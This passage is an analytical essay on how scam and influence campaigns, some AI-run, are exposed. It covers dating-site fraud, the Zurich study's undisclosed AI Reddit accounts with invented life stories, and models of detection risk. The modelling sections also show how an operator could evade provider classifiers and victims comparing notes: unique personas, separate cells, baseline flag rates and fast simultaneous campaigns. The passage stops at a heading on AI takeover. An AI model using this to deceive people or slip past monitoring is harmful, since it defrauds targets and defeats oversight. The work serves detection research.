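When the women complained, the sites often defended the profiles. AmoLatina, the site where Maria met Dan, sent her a prerecorded video of him as proof that he was genuine and threatened legal action if she shared it. Such a threat could discourage a victim from showing the video to people who might recognize him. Elisabeth Carter, a criminologist, told ICIJ that words such as "verified" lead customers to rely on the site's judgment instead of their own.

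The company disputes much of this. It says it pays no models, bans chat operators (people who write under someone else's profile), and requires each profile to belong to the person who uses it. It also says the men Maria complained about had passed its identity checks. ICIJ's interviews and documents contradict the company's account of chat operators, as do the allegations in an American lawsuit now in arbitration. A contractor who called himself Robert Wilson told Elizabeth he had managed a team of these operators. The company says he broke its rules, demanded inflated payments and threatened a disinformation campaign.

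Journalists at ICIJ uncovered the wider pattern because one victim sent them a short anonymous email in October 2025. They then looked for other victims and found them in countries including Norway, Portugal and Australia. The reporters could compare testimony and payment records from women who had never heard of one another. Maria also complained to Malta's consumer authority, which told her that an investigation would not get her money back. When ICIJ published, the authority was still deciding whether to investigate.

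A bill in the US Congress, the Romance Scam Prevention Act, would require dating services to notify everyone who had interacted with a profile that the service later removed for fraud. Victims would then get a warning without having to find one another. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has stalled in the Senate. The bill would not cover profiles that a service never recognizes as fraudulent.

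### The women who found Derek Alldred

Derek Alldred deceived women in person and without AI, but his case shows how much victims may have to do even after they know what happened. *Team of Women Takes Down Serial Romance Scammer, Part 1*, a podcast from AARP, an American organization for older people, tells the story of Linda Dyas, an engineering manager in Minnesota. She knew him as Rich Peterson, a Navy reservist, and lived with him in a house he had bought.

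Missi Brandt, a flight attendant, was dating him at the same time. She became suspicious and looked in his wallet, where she found a driver's license in his real name, Derek Alldred, and credit cards in the name of Linda Dyas. She found pages of arrest records under Alldred's name and sent them to Dyas on Facebook to warn her.

Dyas believed her at once, partly because the message explained things that had already made her uneasy, such as his weekend disappearances. When the two women met, they worked out that he had seen Brandt on weekdays, while Dyas was at work. He had told Brandt he bought a boat for her, but he had paid for it with Dyas's money. He had also emptied Dyas's retirement savings of $225,000.

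Police arrested Alldred the day Dyas called them and released him about two days later. She then called or emailed the county sheriff and a detective about 200 times, and says the sheriff told her nobody had been hurt. Rachel Monroe, who reported on the case for *The Atlantic*, explains that Alldred moved between jurisdictions, so each police force saw only some bad checks or a case of credit card fraud, which looked serious only when combined with his other crimes.

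Dyas and Brandt did that themselves. They found Cindy Pardini in San Francisco through old local news stories. She had been tracking Alldred since dating him three years earlier. AARP's *Team of Women Takes Down Serial Romance Scammer, Part 2* describes how Pardini then reached two women near Dallas who were both seeing him. By then Dyas had also given his fake medals to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which takes false claims of military service seriously. With federal investigators interested, the local police set up a sting and arrested him on June 1, 2017, less than a year after he and Dyas spent the summer together. In August 2018 a judge sentenced him to 24 years.

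Dyas estimates that the con man deceived at least 400 women. One who came forward had lost part of her college fund to him in 1995, 22 years before the arrest that finally kept him in custody. Dyas blames the delay on people's fear of looking stupid. Monroe also had trouble persuading victims to talk, because they expected the press to portray them as gullible.

Targets can't trace an AI persona through a driver's license. They could more easily repeat the second half of the women's work, which was to collect complaints that seemed minor individually and take them to an agency that had its own reason to care.

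### Groups that collect fake profiles

Posting a partner's photograph online is another way to find people who know him. VICE interviewed men whose pictures scammers had stolen, including Victor, who has heard from deceived women since about 2007. He once found his photo on the Facebook page of a stranger who introduced him as her fiancé. Her friends congratulated the couple, and apparently none of them recognized him.

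In 2014 Ruth Grover started ScamHaters United, a Facebook group that exposes fake profiles, and she has built up a large archive of them. She recognized Victor as one of the first men whose photographs scammers used. Grover can compare a new profile with years of old ones, so a woman who brings her a photograph doesn't have to find another victim searching during the same week.

The warning still often comes late. James Scott Geras, a gallery owner whose pictures scammers also stole, heard from a woman whose daughter had uncovered the fraud after five months. By then the scammer had taken everything the woman had except her house.

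These groups depend on scammers reusing photographs. Tim McGuinness, who runs a victims' organization called SCARS, told VICE that low-level scammers still buy sets of pictures that have circulated for 20 years. A scammer with an image generator can show each target a face that appears nowhere else, so neither a web search nor Grover's archive would find a match.

Comparing photographs can also lead people to accuse the wrong man. One woman reported Victor to his employer for fraud, and a man called Geras and threatened to slit his throat for going near the caller's wife. A public list of suspicious partners would need a way to correct such mistakes.

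### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where anyone could have compared notes. Users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers joined these debates through accounts that didn't disclose their use of AI.

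*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes a system that randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model chose the best through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

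The personalized replies won deltas 18% of the time, barely more often than the generic ones, at 17%. The specially trained ones won them 9% of the time and human comments 3%. These figures cover the 478 posts that users had not deleted. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, objects that the models could invent personal experiences, so the comparison with human comments may partly measure the advantage of making things up.

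#### Invented lives

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that 43% of 1,532 archived comments from 33 of the accounts claimed a personal identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. Willison quotes a fourth that described its Salvadoran in-laws and their immigration history.

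That comes to about 20 such claims per account. The draft mentions no step that checked a new claim against the account's earlier ones, so a reader who opened an account's history might well have found contradictory life stories. But few readers had a reason to look, because the comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and almost every discussion contained only one.

The experiment was also tiny compared with the forum. The moderators counted about 1,700 AI comments, or roughly 14 a day. The forum had about 7,000 posts a day, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Someone reading at random would have seen about one AI comment in every 500 posts.

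#### Who noticed

According to the draft, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because users may have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators told the community, they had to explain that one of the forum's rules did not prevent users from discussing the fake accounts, so users may have hesitated to accuse anyone earlier.

Reddit's own systems did better at detecting the accounts. The researchers told the forum that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active until the experiment ended. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators' complaint before banning the accounts if it could detect them.

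The experiment came to light because the researchers revealed it, which a hostile operator would have had no reason to do. They wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the study had ended, as their ethics approval required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told users on April 26. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed the 13 surviving accounts so that people could read the comments in context. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports, and the researchers decided not to publish.

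Jaidka and Ahmed had all the comments in one place, so they could see a pattern that no single comment would have revealed. Compared with human arguments on the forum, the AI comments appealed to authority more often, contradicted people more and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

### Recognizing an AI without help

People are poor at recognizing AI text, so targets may have to compare notes to discover the deception. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. They caught 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model, so an operator doesn't need the strongest system to fool readers.

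Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a forum where Reddit users judge together whether something is AI-made. It measures accuracy only on posts with a known answer, and it warns that commenters may influence one another, which would weaken the benefit of asking many people. When commenters gave reasons, they mostly cited how an item looked or sounded, and a private text conversation offers much less of such evidence.

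Deception could be easier or harder to detect in a long conversation than in a LinkedIn post. Over months, a target sees response times, repeated phrases and refusals to appear on video. One user of the fake dating apps became suspicious within half a day because replies came so quickly at any hour. But months of conversation also build trust. The Iranian activist's contacts knew him and still apparently accepted the AI that imitated him.

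Recognizing AI-written text is also not always enough to expose the deception. Someone who knows that a partner uses a translation tool or a chatbot to polish messages might see nothing wrong with text that sounds like AI. The deception is about who the partner is and what the partner wants, which targets can discover by comparing notes even when the writing doesn't reveal it.

### How many people never notice or report

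The FBI's Operation Level Up identifies victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and notifies them. It has reached more than 8,000 people since early 2024. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports a similar share, 77%, among the 6,475 people notified by June 2025.

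These percentages don't apply to scam victims in general, because the FBI looks for people who are still being defrauded and mostly misses those who have already realized and left. They do show that thousands of people had paid into a fraud without recognizing it. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims more than $225 million in 2025, or about $60,000 for each person it notified. The discovery can be painful, and the FBI referred 38 of these people for suicide intervention.

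Many people who do notice never tell the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 6% of Americans said they had lost money or otherwise fallen victim to a scam in 2025. It estimates their losses at $68 billion, more than four times the amount reported in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites an estimate of 15 million American victims that year, compared with just over three million fraud reports to the FTC.

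Reporting may be much rarer for romance scams. McGuinness told VICE that the FBI puts the share of victims who report at under 7% and that the FTC puts it at 1% to 2%. These figures are secondhand, and differences in definition alone can't easily explain why they are so far from the other estimates. Still, all the estimates imply that most victims don't report. People who were politically persuaded by a campaign but lost no money would have even less reason to file a complaint.

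### A victim who knew and still paid

Jean Booth found another victim, compared notes with her and contacted the police, but kept paying the scammer. Linderman and the Associated Press followed Booth for a year and read more than 10,000 of her messages with "Donnie", a supposed American paratrooper. "Donnie" wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025, when she was 43, recently divorced and newly out of work.

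Booth checked him early on. A friend who worked in information security found almost no trace of him online, which fit his story about special operations, and her first image searches found nothing alarming. In February he asked for money for his daughter's nanny. She told him that part of her had known all along, cried for two days, apologized and sent $7,800.

In April Booth messaged a woman who followed Donnie on Instagram. The woman replied almost at once that he talked like a scammer and that many people had used his photographs. Booth then paid for better image searches and found the real man in a picture his bride had posted. Donnie said someone had stolen his pictures. Booth had sent about $27,000 shortly before this and eventually sent more than $90,000, so most of her losses probably came after she saw the evidence.

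She found another victim through the payment route. Donnie had once given her a mailing address, supposedly a neighbor's, for a cash transfer. On April 26 she drove there, less than an hour from home, and met a woman who had believed for almost a year that Donnie was her boyfriend. He had been sending this woman money and telling her to deposit it in the nanny's account. One deposit of $11,500 had arrived from Booth that day. Passing one victim's money through another may have helped to hide the scammer, but it also connected the two women.

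Booth and the other woman compared his stories and found them remarkably consistent, except that he had told Booth his birthday was in August and the other woman that it was in January. But he had promised himself to both of them, which revealed the deception. He had told each woman that the other was crazy, and had told Booth that he ended the earlier relationship after falling in love with her.

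Then the other woman stopped answering. A different scammer had frightened the woman into buying gift cards, and she had changed her phone number. Booth didn't know this and began to wonder whether the woman had been a victim at all. Booth joined a support group. Strangers there told stories much like hers, but she still doubted that she belonged. She reported Donnie to her local police without telling him and kept wishing him goodnight.

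Booth sent Donnie her last $5,000 in August, from a parking lot in Virginia, after he again failed to arrive. Donnie was the one who gradually stopped writing. In October she sent $400 to another man she had met online, who had already admitted to her that he was a scammer.

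## Whether detection risk grows with the number of conversations

Detection risk grows with the number of conversations as long as each new one is about as easy to notice as the earlier ones. A campaign that targets 100,000 people gives many more people a chance to notice than a small one does, and only one of them has to reach somebody who can act. The risk can stay level or fall if the operator makes each conversation less conspicuous as the campaign expands. One pair of targets comparing notes may not stop a scam, since Jean Booth kept paying her scammer after she had found another of his victims. A fast campaign may also finish before anyone stops it.

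Simple models can show how much detection risk depends on each of these conditions. Nobody has measured the probabilities they use, so the inputs below are illustrative. The results show how risk changes with scale but don't predict it for any real campaign.

### Independent exposure

Suppose a campaign holds N conversations, and each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it. Exposure covers the whole chain of events: somebody notices, reports it, and reaches a person who believes the report and can act. If the conversations are independent, the campaign stays hidden only if none of them exposes it. The risk of exposure is then:

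P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000, the risk is about 1% at 1,000 conversations and 63% at 100,000. As long as the risk is small, it is close to N × p, so ten times as many conversations bring almost ten times the risk. At this rate, the fake dating apps, with 25,000 targets, would have faced a risk of about 22%.

The result depends heavily on p. If p were one in a million, 100,000 conversations would carry a 9.5% risk of exposure. If p were one in 64, as in the earlier example where half of the remaining targets got through each of six steps, the risk would reach 99% after 300 conversations.

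AI lets an operator hold more conversations (N), but it may also make each one less likely to expose the campaign (p). Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, a simulation in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate against accounts run by language models. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites a finding that people recognize AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If AI multiplied N by 100 and divided p by 100, the overall risk would stay about the same, but nobody has shown that AI reduces p by that much.

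### Comparison between targets

Two targets who compare notes can discover what neither could alone, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of targets. Suppose the operator picks N people at random from a population of M, and everyone has k confidants who also confide in them. The population then contains Mk/2 pairs of confidants. The chance that the operator has targeted both members of a given pair is about (N/M)². Multiplying the two gives the expected number of pairs in which both people are targets:

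N²k / (2M)

The table is based on a population of 200 million in which each person has ten confidants, and a 1% chance that two targeted confidants recognize the link between their conversations. The second column repeats the independent model with p set to 1 in 100,000.

| Conversations | Risk from independent exposure | Pairs of confidants both targeted | Risk from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
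| 1,000 | 1% | 0.025 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 250 | 92% |

Victims comparing notes are unlikely to expose a small campaign. But ten times as many targets make about 100 times as many pairs of people who could compare notes, so comparison soon becomes the larger detection risk as a campaign grows.

Operators rarely choose targets at random. If the operator drew 10,000 targets from a community of 2 million people, the targets would include 250 pairs of confidants instead of 2.5. The people who impersonated the Iranian activist ran an even greater risk, because they wrote to one man's contacts, some of whom probably knew each other.

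Online groups raise the risk further because targets can compare notes without being friends. Suppose 1% of 10,000 targets describe their suitor on the same forum. Those 100 people form 4,950 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of recognizing the link, about 50 pairs would do so, and exposure would be nearly certain.

Giving each target a unique persona lowers the risk. If this cut each pair's chance of recognizing the link to 1 in 100,000, the same 4,950 pairs would produce a risk of only 5%. Even with limited reuse, separate personas protect the operator considerably. If each persona talks to five people, and only people who met the same persona can recognize the link, the expected number of pairs of confidants who could do so among 100,000 random targets falls from 250 to about 0.01. That number also grows in proportion to N rather than N², because the operator adds new personas along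 with new targets. A script or payment account shared by all the personas would undo much of this protection.

### Flags in a provider's logs

A provider may notice that its classifiers are flagging more conversations than usual, even before it knows which flags are right. Let T be the number of all conversations in some period, b the share that the classifier normally flags, and r the share of the campaign's conversations that it flags. The provider expects Tb flags, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of about √(Tb). The campaign adds about N(r − b) flags. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives:

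z = N(r − b) / √(Tb)

Suppose T is 100 million and b is 0.1%, so the provider expects 100,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 316. If r is 2%, a campaign of 10,000 conversations adds 190 flags, so z is 0.6. Chance would produce an excess at least that large in about 27% of periods. A campaign of 100,000 conversations adds 1,900 flags, so z is 6, and chance would produce an excess at least that large about once in a billion periods. So although most individual flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, the provider could still detect a large campaign from the total number of flags.

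Looking at a smaller part of the traffic can make the signal clearer. If the 10,000 campaign conversations all fall into one cluster of a million conversations, z rises from 0.6 to 6. This is another reason to group conversations by topic, as Clio does.

A busier service can hide a larger campaign, but not in proportion to its traffic. If T quadruples, the operator can only double N without raising z. Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files such as images, has a similar rule. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a file with four times as many elements can carry only twice as much hidden data at the same risk of detection. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that this rule is not usable as it stands, because a uniform image hides data much less securely than one with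 a lot of texture. A campaign's risk of detection likewise depends on the content of the ordinary conversations around it, since romantic messages would stand out more on a service for accountants than on one for companion apps.

An operator can also remove the signal. If the classifier flags the campaign's chats no more often than anyone else's, r equals b, and z stays at zero no matter how large N gets.

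#### When the normal rate drifts

The formula assumes that the provider knows b and that b doesn't change. But a holiday, an election or a new model could change what people ask and how often the classifier flags conversations. If b rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, a relative increase of 1%, the provider would see 1,000 extra flags even without a campaign. If changes of that size are typical, the standard deviation rises from 316 to about 1,049, and z for the campaign of 100,000 conversations falls from 6 to 1.8. If relative changes of 5% are typical, z falls to about 0.4.

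Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, because the error from a drifting rate grows in proportion to T, while random variation grows only with the square root of T. Once the drift error dominates, a service with ten times the traffic would need a campaign ten times as large to produce the same z.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which tests a detector for groups of harmless-looking software agents that probe a service together, has the same weakness. Changes in workload, scale or season can disrupt the detector's calibration. The tests also gave the detector the start and end of each trial, while a provider has to find a campaign in a continuous stream of traffic.

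A provider can't observe how the same week would have gone without an influence campaign. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating campaigns on an artificial platform with up to 100,000 AI agents and comparing results for the same population with and without the campaign.

The choice of baseline also matters for coordinated accounts. Iannucci and colleagues used four definitions of chance to examine different kinds of activity, such as reposts and hashtags, in known operations. Their theory predicted easy detection in 36% to 84% of these cases, depending on the definition.

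They also calculated that if a group leaves equally strong, independent signals in seven kinds of activity, combining them reduces the signal needed in each to about 38% of what one kind alone would require. The gain was smaller in their data, because they could test the average pair of accounts on only 1.34 kinds of activity, and because different parts of an operation did different things.

### One effect spread over many conversations

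The models so far assume that each new conversation is as risky as the last. But an operator with a fixed goal, such as a certain number of votes or a certain sum of money, could use more conversations to put less pressure on each person. Suppose the operator spreads a total effect E evenly over N conversations, and the chance that any one of them exposes the campaign varies as (E/N)^a. While the total risk is small, it varies as:

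N × (E/N)^a = E^a × N^(1 − a)

For a fixed E, the total varies as N^(1 − a), where a describes how quickly a conversation becomes less suspicious as the pressure falls.

| a | Halving the pressure on each person | Total risk when N rises from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves each conversation's risk unchanged | 100 times higher |
| 0.5 | Cuts it by 29% | 10 times higher |
| 1 | Halves it | Unchanged |
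| 2 | Cuts it by 75% | 100 times lower |

The realistic value of a depends on what gives the campaign away. A false name is about as easy to check whether the scammer wants $100 or $10,000, so a would be close to 0. Losses may work differently, because someone might ignore a $100 loss but call the police over $10,000. A scammer might therefore be safer taking $1 million from 10,000 people than from 100. The small charges on the fake dating apps may have had this advantage.

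Most campaigns probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose the false identity gives each conversation a fixed one-in-a-million chance of exposing the campaign, and the pressure adds a second risk with a = 2, which is one in 1,000 per conversation when there are 100 conversations. The expected number of exposures is then 0.10 at 100 conversations, 0.011 at 1,000 and about 0.006 at 3,200. After that it rises again, to 0.011 at 10,000 and 0.10 at 100,000, because the fixed risk added by more conversations outweighs the reduction in risk from spreading the effect.

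People who hide data in images face a similar choice. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes spreading one message over many images and putting more of it into images that can hide more. An operator could likewise put more pressure on targets who trust the persona completely or have nobody to confide in. Analysts detect data spread this way by combining weak evidence from many images, much as a provider can combine flags from one account.

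Spreading manipulation across many conversations may not hide its total effect, however. In a simulation in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, adding 80 AI agents with opposing views raised the share of participants against a position by 12.5% in a debate on abortion and by 33.2% in one on capitalism. Individual messages looked ordinary, and the influence was visible only in the overall distribution of opinions. Pollsters could in principle notice such a shift whether it came from 100 intense conversations or 10,000 gentle ones. But opinions shift for many reasons, so a poll alone wouldn't show that manipulation was the cause.

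The assumption of a fixed goal may also be wrong. An operator who can run 100 times as many conversations may want 100 times the money. The pressure on each person then stays the same, and the total detection risk again grows with the number of conversations.

### Shared flaws and separate cells

Conversations written by one model from one set of instructions are likely to have the same flaws, so their chances of being detected aren't independent. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of containing a noticeable flaw. If it does, each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the campaign, and if it doesn't, none can. The average chance is still 1 in 100,000 per conversation.

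At 1,000 conversations the risk is about 1%, as in the independent model. At 100,000 it is 10% instead of 63%, and it can't go higher because 90% of campaigns like this have nothing to find. When conversations succeed or fail together, a very large campaign may be less likely to be detected than the independent model predicts.

Once someone discovers a flaw shared across a campaign, it can lead investigators to the rest of the campaign. The Bangladeshi operator's batch format, for example, connected 29 Claude accounts. An operator can limit this damage by dividing the campaign into cells that share no accounts, personas or scripts.

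Suppose the operator divides 100,000 conversations into 100 cells of 1,000. In the independent model, there is still a 63% chance that somebody exposes at least one cell, but the operator loses only one cell in 100 on average. Cells give the operator more protection against targets comparing notes. If the operator assigns people to cells at random, only about 1% of the 250 pairs of targeted confidants will be in the same cell. If only those pairs can recognize a link, the risk from comparison falls from 92% to 2.5%.

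Cells don't reduce the total number of flags in a provider's logs. If all 100 cells use the same provider, z is still 6. To lower it, the operator would have to spread the cells over several providers or run some on private hardware.

Keeping cells separate is also difficult. The people impersonating the Iranian activist kept their accounts apart but shared a playbook. In the simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, a manager that never posts on the platform guides the campaign's accounts through private channels. Other users can't see the manager, but if a real campaign ran one on a commercial model, the model's provider might find the instructions for every cell in one place.

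### Conversations that run at the same time

Running conversations at the same time can help an operator finish before anyone intervenes. Suppose each conversation lasts 14 days and has a one-in-a-million chance per day of alerting someone, who then needs ten days to get the campaign shut down. The operator can contact 100,000 targets all at once or in ten groups of 10,000, one after another.

| | All at once | Ten groups in turn |
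|---|---|---|
| Length of the campaign | 14 days | 140 days |
| Chance that it alerts someone | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of a shutdown before it ends | 33% | 73% |

Both campaigns have the same total number of conversation days, so they are equally likely to alert someone. But when all the conversations run at once, an alert after the fourth day comes too late to stop the campaign. If each conversation took ten days or less, nobody could stop it in time. The slower campaign also gives investigators a chance to protect people the operator hasn't yet contacted.

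Ten days is optimistic compared with several real cases. The French advertising agency kept its access to Claude for at least eleven weeks after its sites all published a burst of articles at once, and Iran's Bogus Bylines operation went unexposed for at least fifteen months. Olejnik and colleagues note that important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded.

A fast campaign is easier to see in a provider's statistics, though. Suppose 100 million conversations pass through the provider every two weeks, with the same flag rates as before. The simultaneous campaign produces a z-score of 6 in one two-week period. The slower one produces 0.6 in each of ten periods, or 1.9 if the provider pools all ten. Running a campaign quickly therefore reduces the operator's risk from complaints that arrive slowly, but increases the risk of detection by a provider that checks its totals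 promptly.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

A campaign's own staff can expose it too. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modeled how long a group of N conspirators can keep a secret if each has a chance p per year of leaking it, deliberately or by accident. When N is constant, the probability of a leak within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the same one the independent model uses, applied to one year. Grimes treats it as the expected number of leaks per year, and the rest of the formula adds up the risk over time.

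To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee experiment, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
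| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes took the lowest leak rate, which favors the conspirators. Even so, to keep the risk of a leak at or below 5%, a conspiracy could include at most 2,531 people over five years, or 1,257 over ten. If all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 had been part of a faked Moon landing, the chance of a leak would have passed 95% in under four years.

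#### Problems with the formula

The original paper also considered groups that shrink as members die. Its formula allowed the probability that a secret had already leaked to fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing risk, so the probability can never fall. The main results didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

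The formula also caps expected leaks at one per unit of time, however many people take part, so the answer depends on the unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks and finds that a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. Counting in years, with the same people and leak rate, gives about 160 weeks. The simpler formula L = 1 − e^(−Npt) gives about 44 weeks in either unit, so Grimes's yearly version understates the risk for very large groups.

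#### What the critics dispute

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more basic objection that we can't tell from three exposed conspiracies how many others were never discovered. Grimes acknowledges that this could make his estimate of p too high but considers it unlikely, because he deliberately chose his other estimates to favor the conspirators.

Hagen also objects to counting an institution's entire staff as people who knew the secret. If only 300 people had known about a faked Moon landing, the same p would mean that exposure took more than 2,400 years to become 95% likely, instead of under four. Grimes probably overcounted the people who knew about PRISM as well, which would make p too low. The two errors would cancel out only if a similar share of the staff knew in both cases.

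Hagen points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden provided proof in 2013. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. For example, an operator who wants to influence one election may not care if somebody exposes the campaign a year later.

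Hagen still accepts that, other things being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed. Hagen and Grimes mainly disagree about whether anyone can calculate the risk, and the differences between Grimes's own estimates support Hagen's doubts.

#### Why targets are different from insiders

Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments about leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone. AI makes this exception more important because an operator can reach an enormous number of targets with very few staff. Doing the dating-app network's conversations by hand would have taken nearly 500 full-time workers. At the highest leak rate in Grimes's table, a group of 500 has about an 11% chance of a leak within a year, compared with about 0.1% for a group of five. The risk that a target exposes a campaign can therefore rise while the risk of a staff leak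 falls.

Grimes's estimates of p don't apply to targets. An insider knows the secret and may have documents to prove it, but has a reason to stay silent, such as a job, loyalty or fear of prosecution. A target usually doesn't want to protect the operator, but has to discover that there is a secret and can then prove only what happened in one conversation.

### Why published cases don't give a detection rate

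We can't estimate p for targets from caught campaigns alone, because a detection rate also requires a count of the campaigns that escaped. The nine operations Anthropic published could be nine out of ten or nine out of 9,000. They may not even represent what the company caught, since it chose the most notable ones.

A rising number of detections is just as ambiguous. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) cites a European Union count of 750 incidents of foreign information manipulation in the year to November 2023, nearly twice as many as the year before. Incidents may have become more common, or analysts may have caught a larger share of them.

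The sizes of caught campaigns can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 operators hold 1,000 conversations each, ten others hold 100,000 each, and the independent model applies with p at 1 in 100,000. Investigators would catch about ten of the small campaigns and six of the large ones. Most published cases would then be small, even though each large campaign was over 60 times as likely to be caught.

Studies of detection methods often have the same gap. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tested its detector on campaigns that Twitter had already identified. It assumed that the data contained no others and that Twitter had found every account involved. If the detector had found a real campaign that Twitter missed, the test would have counted this as a mistake. *Paths to Influence* (2023) warns that research based on platforms' disclosures may also miss activity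 on platforms that don't report.

### Estimating how many campaigns nobody found

When two observers search separately, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and health researchers use it to count groups that surveys undercount. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* describes it as estimating the number of unobserved people from the pattern of overlap between lists.

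Suppose a provider finds 40 campaigns, a platform finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The platform found 12 of the provider's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, its 30 cases imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the observers found 58 different campaigns, so about 42 escaped both. The Chapman method, a common adjustment for small samples, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of about 97 campaigns.

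*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method to French hospital cases, lists the method's requirements. Every case must be real and meet the same definition in both sources, and researchers must recognize all the cases that appear in both. The sources must cover the same period and place, and the population must not change during that period. Each case must have an equal chance of capture, and the sources must be independent.

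Threat investigators routinely break the last condition by sharing tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan account and told Meta about the Burke Institute network. Suppose the provider in the example tells the platform about eight campaigns that the platform had missed. The platform's list grows to 38 and the overlap to 20, so the estimated total falls to 76. The tips have lowered the estimated number of undetected campaigns from 42 to 18, even though the observers still know about the same 58.

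Other mistakes push the estimate in the opposite direction. The true total in each of these examples is 100.

| What happens | Provider's list | Platform's list | Recognized overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| The provider shares eight tips | 40 | 38 | 20 | 76 |
| Different names hide four matches | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |
| The observers look for different kinds of campaign | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 |

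In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) compare shared referrals to netting fish, setting some aside and counting them again in the second sample. They simulated a population of 200,000 people in which two sources referred some of their cases to a third. A model that assumed the sources were independent estimated the total at 154,400.

They also found that a statistical model can fit the known cases perfectly and still give a poor estimate of the unknown ones. With real data on problem drug users in England, four models fitted equally well but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how the data sources were related. For manipulation campaigns, providers and platforms could supply that information by recording which campaigns each had found before receiving a tip. In the example, removing the eight tipped campaigns from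 the platform's list would bring the estimate back to 100.

The estimates also become unstable when there is too little overlap between sources, according to *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population*. If a provider with 40 cases and a platform with 30 had only three in common, the estimated total would be 400 cases. Losing one of those matches would raise it to 600.

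Even with careful records and plenty of overlap, the method can't count campaigns that neither observer had any chance of finding. Suppose another 400 operators run models on their own hardware and talk to people only through encrypted messages. If none of them appears on either list, the estimate is still 100, although the true number is 500.

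## When the manipulator is the model itself

The campaigns in the previous section all had human operators. Some writers on AI risk worry more about a model that manipulates people for its own ends and uses their help to take control away from humans. Such a model would leave different evidence than a scammer or a propaganda office would, and one company would hold most of it.

### The takeover argument

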